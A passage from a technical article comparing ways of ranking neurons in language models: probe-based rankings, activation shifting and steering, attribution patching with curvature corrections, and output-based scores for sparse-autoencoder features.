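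Shifting worked far better than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 PROBELESS neurons made the model get 49% of the words wrong, and 37% of all predictions had the correct lemma with the wrong gender. So about three quarters of the errors were the intended kind. Zeroing the same neurons made the model get 1% of the words wrong, and 0% of all predictions had the correct lemma with the wrong gender.

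As one would hope, shifting neurons from the top of any ranking always had more effect than shifting random ones, and shifting neurons from the bottom had no effect. Shifting random neurons raised the error rate slightly at most. For PROBELESS, however, the formula nearly guarantees that shifting the bottom neurons has little effect, because their average activation is almost the same for every label and even a coefficient of 8 hardly moves them.

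### Which ranking changed the most words

Antverg and Belinkov compare the rankings at what they call the saturation point, where shifting further neurons stops raising the score by at least 5% for two steps in a row. A good ranking reaches a high score with few neurons. These are six of their results, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets:

| Model | Attribute and layer | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | PROBELESS |
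|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Multilingual BERT | Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Multilingual BERT | English number, layer 7 | 9% (50) | 7% (30) | 11% (50) |
| Multilingual BERT | English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| XLM-R | French number, layer 2 | 14% (110) | 6% (100) | 24% (50) |
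| XLM-R | English tense, layer 7 | 34% (50) | 5% (50) | 9% (60) |

XLM-R is another multilingual model with 768 neurons per layer. The researchers also tested three BERT-type models that each handle only one of the languages. In each of these settings there are 24 comparisons, from eight combinations of language and attribute in three layers. Counting which ranking has the highest score in each gives:

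| Model | PROBELESS | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

PROBELESS leads clearly in multilingual BERT and by much less in XLM-R, where Antverg and Belinkov treat it and LINEAR as roughly equal. For English tense, however, LINEAR has the highest score in every layer of every model, although PROBELESS usually needs fewer neurons. Many of the other differences are small (17% against 16% for French gender in layer 7 of multilingual BERT), and the tables include no margins of error.

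The Gaussian ranking did well in the probing tests, especially with small sets of neurons. But when the researchers shifted the neurons' activations, it scored lowest in all 24 comparisons in XLM-R and never scored highest in multilingual BERT. They suspect that its success in probing came from the probe's tendency to memorise words rather than from the ranking itself. This reversal is their main basis for concluding that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same.

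*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) ranked the methods in a similar order by scoring how well each method's neuron ranking agrees with those from other methods. PROBELESS mostly scored slightly higher than Linguistic Correlation Analysis, and GAUSSIAN scored far lower. Methods that look only at activations can agree on neurons that the model ignores, so these scores are not independent evidence that the model uses the highly ranked neurons. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) adopted PROBELESS to find neurons for particular concepts because it is fast and avoids the limitations of probes, reasons unrelated to whether the model uses the neurons.

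### The shift favours neurons with large differences

PROBELESS has an advantage in this test that has nothing to do with how the model uses its neurons. The total distance by which a shift moves the top $k$ neurons is

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j\,\big\lvert q_j(l') - q_j(l) \big\rvert$$

For an attribute with two labels, PROBELESS sorts neurons by the same difference that appears in this sum, and the top-ranked neurons get the largest coefficients. For any $k$, no other ranking shifts the neurons further in total, so LINEAR and GAUSSIAN shift them less with the same coefficients. This is an inference from the two formulas, not a finding of Antverg and Belinkov, but it fits their observation that PROBELESS had a significantly higher error rate than the other two. They interpret the extra errors as a sign that its neurons also serve other attributes.

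The advantage is partly justified, because a neuron whose average differs a lot between tenses also sends a larger difference to later layers in ordinary text, so it has more opportunity to affect the output. But a fair comparison would adjust the coefficients until every ranking moved the activations equally far or caused the same number of unrelated errors. LINEAR's wins on English tense are more convincing than its wins elsewhere would be in a neutral test, because it won with the weaker push.

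A 2026 study tested a similar suspicion in models that generate text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for feed-forward units that are specific to one language. It compares a unit's activations in languages $a$ and $b$ by the overlap of their distributions:

$$\text{overlap}(a, b) = \int \min\big(p_a(v),\, p_b(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap between two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method selects units with little overlap between one language and the others, then replaces each unit's activation with its average over the other languages. It therefore shifts each unit's activation by the same separation between languages that it used to select the unit.

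As a control, the researchers took random units from the same layers and moved each by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart, about 1.6 to 2.2. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, moving the selected units raised the prediction error in their own language by 1.198 on average. Moving the random units raised it by only 0.013, and raised the error in other languages just as much, so distance alone does not explain the effect. However, because random units carry little information about language, the control can't show whether the method gives a fair comparison between two rankings that both find informative neurons.

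The same paper has direct evidence that the choice of intervention can decide which ranking wins. It compares its own selection with LAPE, an older method that selects units by how often they have positive activations in each language. The figures are increases in prediction error for the language in question:

| Model and language | LAPE, set to zero | New method, set to zero | LAPE, other languages' average | New method, other languages' average |
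|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Qwen3 4B, Spanish | 0.821 | 0.595 | 0.997 | 1.519 |

For Spanish in Qwen3, LAPE's units matter more when the researchers set activations to zero, and the new method's units matter more when they set them to the average for other languages. This is because zeroing hardly changes units that are already near zero, as the English row shows. On English text, the new method's English units average within about half a standard deviation of zero, while their average on other languages is about 1.6 standard deviations away. Someone who tried only zeroing would conclude that these units do nothing for English.

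### Equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, though they test whole directions rather than single neurons. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. They set the strength for each direction so that it changed the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences by the same fixed amount. This kept any direction from appearing more effective simply because it disturbed the model more.

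They varied the direction with a single setting, $\lambda$:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average vectors of the two labels, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary together within each label, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$, the direction behaves like a probe that compensates for noise. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches $\Delta\mu$. For two labels, PROBELESS ranks neurons by the size of their entries in $\Delta\mu$, while LINEAR uses a probe's weights, so a large $\lambda$ roughly corresponds to PROBELESS and a small $\lambda$ to LINEAR.

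In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to $\Delta\mu$ than the best probing direction was. For truthfulness, steering along a direction near the best probe changed the score gap between the true answer and the best false one only 21% to 64% as much as steering along $\Delta\mu$ did. The best steering direction was also closer to $\Delta\mu$ in a rerun with matching texts for probing and steering, and in 59 of 60 combinations in a comparison across layers.

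The example with $h_1 = y + n$ and $h_2 = n$ shows why the two can differ. The label changes the average of $h_1$ but not of $h_2$, so $\Delta\mu$ points along $h_1$. The probe $h_1 - h_2$ points halfway between $h_1$ and the negative of $h_2$, at 45 degrees to $\Delta\mu$. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction moves $h_1$ by only 0.71 and also moves $h_2$, which carries no information about the label. If the model's behaviour depends on $h_1$ alone, this push is 71% as effective as one of the same length along $\Delta\mu$. Sadeghi and Becker predicted the steering results from such angles and the permitted strength. Their predictions closely matched the shape of the measured curves, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00.

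This gives PROBELESS some support that doesn't depend on larger shifts, but the difference in means was not always the best direction. With matching texts, a direction near the best probe moved Gemma's truthfulness gap 30% further than $\Delta\mu$ did, and the best direction lay between the two. For sentiment, an intermediate direction outperformed $\Delta\mu$ by 27% to 56% in the main experiment, but this gain disappeared in two of the three models when the texts matched.

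### What a changed word shows about use

Even a fair test of this kind would measure something narrower than how a model uses its neurons in ordinary language modelling. Because Antverg and Belinkov left every word visible, the model could copy "makes" from its input without inferring from the context that the sentence needs a present-tense verb. Predicting the tense of a hidden word may depend on different neurons. In the amnesic probing experiments, removing phrase-boundary information from BERT's last layer did not reduce accuracy on visible words but slightly reduced it on hidden ones.

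The large coefficients are another reason for caution. Suppose a model writes "makes" when the sum of two neurons' contributions is positive and "made" when it is negative. One neuron contributes 2 for present-tense verbs and −2 for past-tense verbs, and the other contributes 0.2 and −0.2.

| Shift applied to the weaker neuron | Its contribution | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 2.2 | "makes" |
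| Coefficient 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | "makes" |
| Coefficient 8 | −3.0 | −1.0 | "made" |

The weaker neuron supplies less than a tenth of the evidence in the intact model, and moving it to its usual past-tense value does not change the output. Shifting it with a coefficient of 8 changes "makes" to "made", which counts as a complete success. The shift shows that a neuron can change the output tense, but not how much the model relies on that neuron when activations stay in their normal range.

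Overshooting is a sensible way to control the output, because a shift of 50 neurons has to overcome more than 700 others that still carry the original label. A coefficient of 1 would give a more informative test of what the model normally uses, even if the score were lower. Low maximum coefficients did give low scores, which suggests that 50 or so neurons seldom determine the attribute by themselves at ordinary values.

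### Shifts in models that generate text

Later work has confirmed that shifts can change grammatical properties in much larger models. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered tense and aspect (for example, whether an action is ongoing or completed) in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They added a direction for the desired value at every generation step. When prompted to write any sentence, Llama produced a well-formed sentence in the chosen tense 94% of the time, and Qwen did so 96% of the time. For aspect, the figures were 66% and 51%.

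Shifting activations succeeded less often when the model had an existing sentence to work from, and scores were highest on the task with no original verb to preserve. When the model had to repeat a sentence or put it into another tense or aspect, results ranged from 18%, for aspect in both models, to 73%, for tense in Qwen. Each figure is the best from a search over all layers and many strengths, so a typical setting does worse.

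Klerings and colleagues judged the output by feeding it back into the unaltered model and applying probes for tense and aspect. Their selectivity score requires that steering tense leave aspect unchanged, and vice versa. It is therefore stricter about other grammatical properties than the score for multilingual BERT, but it doesn't check that the verb stays the same. This omission matters because badly chosen steering strengths and layers changed the topic and produced degenerate text.

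The language-specific units described above allow a test closer to the level of single neurons. The researchers split the English units by whether their average activation on English text was positive or negative, then shifted the activations in each group to make the model switch languages. Shifting the units with positive averages switched the output into English in 96% of texts, but switched it from English into another language in only 15%. For the units with negative averages, the figures were 71% and 75%. All of these units were selected because they distinguish English from other languages, but that criterion didn't show which switch each group could produce.

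None of these studies repeats the comparison of LINEAR, GAUSSIAN and PROBELESS in a model that generates text, but they support the broader point that a score based on activations poorly predicts the effect of steering. On medical tasks, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found essentially no correlation (−0.002) between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on that case. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, picking the sparse-autoencoder features most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

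Two further studies changed the selection itself. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted its probes to directions in which changing the activations strongly affects later layers. Steering improved substantially, especially in early and middle layers, while the probes detected the concept almost as well as before. The unrestricted probes had evidently put weight on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later layers.

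*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature in Google's Gemma 2 models two scores, both based on the words that the feature should favour given its direction. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the model's output when the feature is turned up. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

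## Ranking neurons by their effect on the model's output

Researchers can also rank neurons directly by their effect on the model's output. They choose an output measure $M$, such as the log-probability the model gives the correct next word, and score each neuron by how far $M$ falls when they change its activation. Unlike a probe's weights or cross-model correlation, this score depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron.

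### Ablation, patching and the gradient

For neuron $j$ with activation $h_j$, the score on one prompt is

$$\Delta_j = M(h) - M(h;\ h_j \leftarrow v)$$

where the second term is the output measure after the researcher has replaced $h_j$ with $v$ and let the model finish its computation. If $v$ is zero, $\Delta_j$ is the neuron's ablation effect. If $v$ is the neuron's activation on another prompt, researchers call the procedure activation patching. The two prompts usually differ in one detail, such as a name, so that the score reflects the neuron's part in handling that detail.

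Both scores require a separate forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for every neuron. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats each feed-forward unit at each position in the text as a separate component. Measuring every such component in the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one prompt of 1,024 words or word parts.

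A first-order estimate avoids this by assuming that $M$ changes along a straight line:

$$\hat{\Delta}_j = (h_j - v)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}$$

For ablation, $v$ is zero and the estimate is the activation times the gradient. One backward pass, which works back from the output to the input, gives the derivatives for all neurons at once. These are the costs of scoring $N$ neurons on one prompt:

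| Score | Value for neuron $j$ | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | $M(h) - M(h;\ h_j \leftarrow 0)$ | $N + 1$ | 0 |
| Patching effect | $M(h) - M(h;\ h_j \leftarrow h'_j)$ | $N + 2$ | 0 |
| Estimated ablation effect | $h_j\,\partial M/\partial h_j$ | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated patching effect | $(h_j - h'_j)\,\partial M/\partial h_j$ | 2 | 1 |

Here $h'_j$ is the neuron's activation on the other prompt. To rank neurons over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates. If they averaged the signed estimates, a neuron that raises $M$ by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half would score zero.

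### When the response is curved

The estimate can put neurons in the wrong order. Suppose the output measure is

$$M = 10\,\sigma(h_1) + 0.8\,h_2, \qquad \sigma(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h}}$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1.

| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Estimated ablation effect | True ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 4.53 |
| $h_2$ | 2.5 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

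The estimate ranks $h_2$ first, although removing $h_1$ does more than twice as much damage. At $h_1 = 3$, the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient is small, but setting $h_1$ to zero moves it down the steep part of the curve.

Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in attention layers, where the weight on one word may already be close to its maximum. They also describe errors that occur when a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the true total is 0.5, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.05. To reduce these cancellation errors, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which requires one extra backward pass per layer.

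Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding a term for the curvature. For a single neuron, this gives

$$\Delta_j \approx (h_j - v)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j} - \frac{1}{2}(h_j - v)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial h_j^2}$$

The correction raises the estimate for $h_1$ by 1.84 to 3.20, which is enough to rank the two neurons correctly. Going from 3 to 0 in two steps and correcting each step gives 4.44, close to the true 4.53.

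The curvature comes mainly from the layers that follow a component. When Zhang and Wang corrected for only the curvature of a unit's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which is worse than with no correction. The table gives their average error, as a share of the range of measured effects, for the five components with the largest measured effects. The tasks are recalling facts and naming the right person, as in the sentence about Mary and John.

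| Model and task | Estimate | With one correction | With five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

A single correction can overshoot, as it did in Pythia, and on factual recall a large error remained even after five steps. Each correction takes two backward passes per component. Zhang and Wang therefore correct only the components whose curvature term is large relative to the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In the example, the ratio for $h_1$ is 1.36, so it would be flagged.

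One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by estimated effect, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Across all heads, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between estimated and measured effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72 depending on the model and task, so the estimate put between about two thirds and 86% of pairs of heads in the right order.

For feed-forward units measured after their activation function, the correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a nearly linear response, which would support ranking such units by activation times gradient. But the improvement could also be small because the remaining error has some other source.

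Another option is to measure a few components exactly and use the results to adjust the remaining estimates. On a single prompt, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the other estimates using the median error of a small measured sample. Over many prompts of one task, it corrects for each component's recurring error, which it learns from a few of the prompts.

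### An ablation score against a label-based score

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared a score that uses the model's output with one that does not. They gave five language models a short record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They defined a neuron as a single dimension of an attention head's output. They used ablation and other tests to select one to nine heads per model, then ranked the neurons in those heads.

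One ranking used the ablation effect on the log-probability of the answer's first token (a word or part of a word). The other used information gain, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the prompt asks for network information or is an ordinary arithmetic question:

$$\text{IG}_j = H(Y) - \sum_b P(b)\,H(Y \mid b)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $b$ is one of eight ranges of activation, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With equal numbers of prompts with each label, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The information gain is therefore 1 bit for a neuron whose activation always determines the label and 0 for an uninformative neuron.

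The table compares the neurons at the top of the two rankings. It also gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) of a detector for network requests that uses only the top ablation neuron. The new data has network records from a different source, with trivia questions as the negative cases.

| Model | Top neurons of the two rankings | AUC, original source | AUC, new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
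| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neurons | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neurons | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neurons | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The rankings agreed on the top neuron in only one of the five models. Some of the disagreement may have little to do with the difference between causation and correlation. The ablation score is computed by zeroing a neuron at every position in the prompt, while information gain uses only its activation at the last position. The label is also easy to predict, so many neurons may predict it almost perfectly, leaving tiny differences to determine which ranks first. Kadir and colleagues suspect that several neurons carry overlapping versions of the same signal. But both rankings covered only heads that had already passed causal tests, which should have made agreement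 more likely. In Qwen3-8B only one head passed, so both top neurons had to come from that head.

Qwen3-8B provides the clearest evidence that the two scores measure different things. The neuron whose removal hurt the answer most had an AUC of 0.665 for identifying what kind of question the model was answering, while random neurons from the model's whole pool averaged 0.728.

In the other four models, the top ablation neuron was an excellent indicator on the original data, but in three of them the detector based on that neuron performed close to or below chance on the new source. Detectors that used the full selected heads kept an AUC of at least 0.971. These figures measure what a neuron's activation predicts, so they do not show whether its effect on the answer also failed to carry over.

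### Eight ways of scoring feed-forward units

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* compares eight scores for picking out important feed-forward units in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used each score to find small groups of units that do a recurring job, such as choosing a word that begins with a vowel after "an", and counted how many predictions the groups could account for.

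For each score, they ran a million prompts and recorded the five top-scoring units in every layer they used. They linked units that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and divided the linked units into groups of 2 to 128. They then tested the groups on 852,263 other prompts. A group "explains" a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of one or more layers:

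- Removing the group changes the model's next-word probabilities substantially.
- Removing the other feed-forward units in those layers changes them little.
- Removing the group and the other units together changes them substantially, so the layers matter to the prediction.

The researchers measured change using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They required a divergence of at least 0.7 for a substantial change and at most 0.2 for a small one. A few units that score highly on more than a fifth of all prompts stayed in place throughout the last two tests.

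The table gives the share of prompts that at least one of the first 10,000 groups explained.

| Score used to pick units | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top word's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next word's log-probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two words | 8.74% |
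| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the unit's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Every score that uses the gradient did at least twice as well as every score that uses only activations or fixed weights. Multiplying the two did better than either alone. This fits the Gemma experiment, where neither the derivative nor alignment with a probe worked well by itself.

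The researchers made the shuffled groups by swapping units between the first row's groups within each layer. The shuffled groups therefore still consist of units that influence the output, but in the wrong combinations. The shuffled groups explained slightly more prompts than the groups based on activation alone, so choosing units by activation was no better than combining influential units at random.

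None of the eight scores uses a label, so this isn't a direct test of probe rankings. The three tests also measure changes in the output, which favours scores that take the output into account, though that is reasonable when the question is which units matter to the output. But even the best score left about 90% of prompts unexplained, perhaps because many predictions don't depend on small groups of units, or because the method failed to group the right ones.

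Agreement with earlier findings independently supports the activation-times-gradient score. Other researchers had identified 28 units in layer 18 of the same model that carry out addition. The 40 units in that layer with the highest average scores on addition prompts included 17 of those 28, whereas 40 units chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would include 0.08 on average. On questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known units.

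### Features that respond and features that act

The same distinction, between responding to the text and changing the output, appears in sparse-autoencoder features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, base both their input score and their output score on the 20 words that a feature's direction favours most, a set $\ell$. The input score is the share of the words that activate the feature most strongly, $T$, that are also in $\ell$:

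$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they turn the feature up strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever word in $\ell$ the model then ranks highest:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ is that word's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. If turning the feature up makes a previously unlikely word the model's first choice with a probability of 0.8, the score is close to 0.8.

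One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately did not visibly change the topic, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up to a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

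Few features score highly on both measures. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and found high input scores mainly in the first half of the network and high output scores mainly in the last third. In the middle layers, both scores were usually low. Some of those features may affect the output only in combination with others, or in ways that a list of 20 words cannot capture.

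Filtering out features with low output scores roughly doubled how often the steered text contained the intended words, while random filtering brought no significant improvement. This measure uses the same 20 words as the output score, so the two should agree to some extent. On a separate steering benchmark, AxBench, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published scores. The gain was smaller compared with their own rerun without the filter. Scores rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one of the two layers tested (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other (a factor of 1.2).

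### Requiring both properties

A ranking can combine selectivity for a label with an effect on the output. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this in Neural FOXP2, a method for making Llama 3 8B answer in Hindi or Spanish by default. They score learned features rather than raw neurons, although they call the selected ones "language neurons":

$$\text{score}_j = \max(S_j, 0) \times \max(C_j, 0)$$

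$S_j$ is the feature's average activation on Hindi prompts minus its average on English prompts with the same meaning, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. $C_j$ measures how much a slight increase in the feature raises the total probability of Hindi words relative to that of English words over the first three steps of the answer, per unit of increase.

A feature with a selectivity of 2 and no effect scores zero, although a ranking by selectivity alone might put it near the top. However, because the score multiplies selectivity by effect, a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. For example, a feature with $S = 4$ and $C = 0.1$ ties with one that has $S = 0.5$ and $C = 0.8$. Setting a minimum for each factor would more strictly enforce the requirement that a feature have both.

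The reported results are good. The unedited model gave Hindi words 0.55 less probability than English words on average, and with the full method it gave them 0.30 more. Editing the same number of random features only reduced the deficit to 0.49. But the full method also selects directions and layers, and the comparison doesn't include features chosen by selectivity alone or by effect alone, so it can't show that requiring both is better. Saha and colleagues also describe some of their findings as what the method "is expected to" achieve, which is a reason to wait for a replication.

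### What an output-based ranking leaves open

A large ablation effect does not reveal what a neuron represents. If removing a neuron lowers the probability of "makes", the neuron may carry the tense, the identity of the verb or a constant that later layers rely on. A more specific output measure, such as the score of "makes" minus the score of "made", narrows the possibilities. Both words are forms of the same verb, so a neuron that supports them equally has an effect near zero. Even then, a neuron could affect the choice because it responds to a word such as "yesterday" elsewhere in the sentence.

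Identifying what the neurons do is therefore a separate step. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* used a second language model to classify each group of neurons, based on up to 100 prompts and the original model's predictions before and after the group was removed. The second model assigned 42% of the groups to common phrases and 3% to grammar. The researchers warn that such labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

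The ranking also depends on the prompts. Yavuz selected units whose activations could turn right answers into wrong ones, such as "Scar" into "Simba". The same units usually still did this when he rephrased the question, but they had much weaker effects on other questions.

Finally, the weaknesses of the intervention also affect the ranking. For each of 11 questions, Yavuz selected one group of 12 units in Qwen3-1.7B to patch and another to zero. On three questions, patching the first group changed the answer to the intermediate name or place, while zeroing the second left the answer essentially the same. For instance, Qwen normally answers "Atlantic Ocean" to a question about Portugal's coast. It answered "Portugal" after patching and still named the ocean after zeroing.

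The gradient estimate has the same problem because it also depends on which value replaces the activation. The units in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities hardly varied, so for the same gradient, the estimated effect of zeroing one is typically about 21 times that of replacing its activation with the average. A ranking by activation times gradient can therefore put a unit that hardly varies at the top. Redundancy can have the opposite effect on a ranking by single ablations, putting units that matter near the bottom.

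### Where a probe ranking still helps

Probes and other label-based scores can help describe what an influential neuron responds to. Once ablation has shown that a neuron matters, the researcher can check whether its activation differs between past and present verbs, singular and plural nouns, or early and late positions. These checks can also rule out a description. In Qwen3-8B, the most influential neuron was not a usable detector of network requests, despite its effect on the answers.

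A probe ranking can also be used to choose which neurons to ablate. Ablating each of the 2,000 neurons in the 2018 translation model and testing on 1,000 sentences would take two million translations, while ablating only the top 100 would take 100,000. The top-ranked neurons are likely to be a better choice than random ones, since shifting the top neurons of any of the three rankings in multilingual BERT changed more words than shifting random neurons did.

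Ranking neurons by activation times gradient gives a similar shortlist, but it needs no labels and relates more directly to the output. A probe is most useful when no simple output measure isolates the property. Tense often decides between two forms of a verb, so a researcher can choose an $M$ that isolates it. A word's syntactic role rarely decides between two particular words, but a probe can still predict the role.

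The cut-off for a shortlist should be generous. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* replaced the lower half of several top-$k$ lists of features with random picks from ranks just above and below the cut-off. Some of the new sets steered the model better than the original lists. With enough random draws, some would do better by chance, but the result still suggests that small differences in rank mean little. To allow for errors in his ranking, Yavuz measured the effects of the 300 units with the highest estimates. He kept the six with the largest measured effects and added the next six by estimate so as not to exclude units that are weak on their own.

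Testing the neurons on a shortlist can rule out those that don't matter, but it can't find important neurons that were left off. To check for missed components, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that their estimate ranked low, and use the results to put a statistical limit on how large any remaining effects are likely to be. The same check would work for a probe ranking. If changing random groups of low-ranked neurons often alters the output, the shortlist is missing neurons that the model uses.
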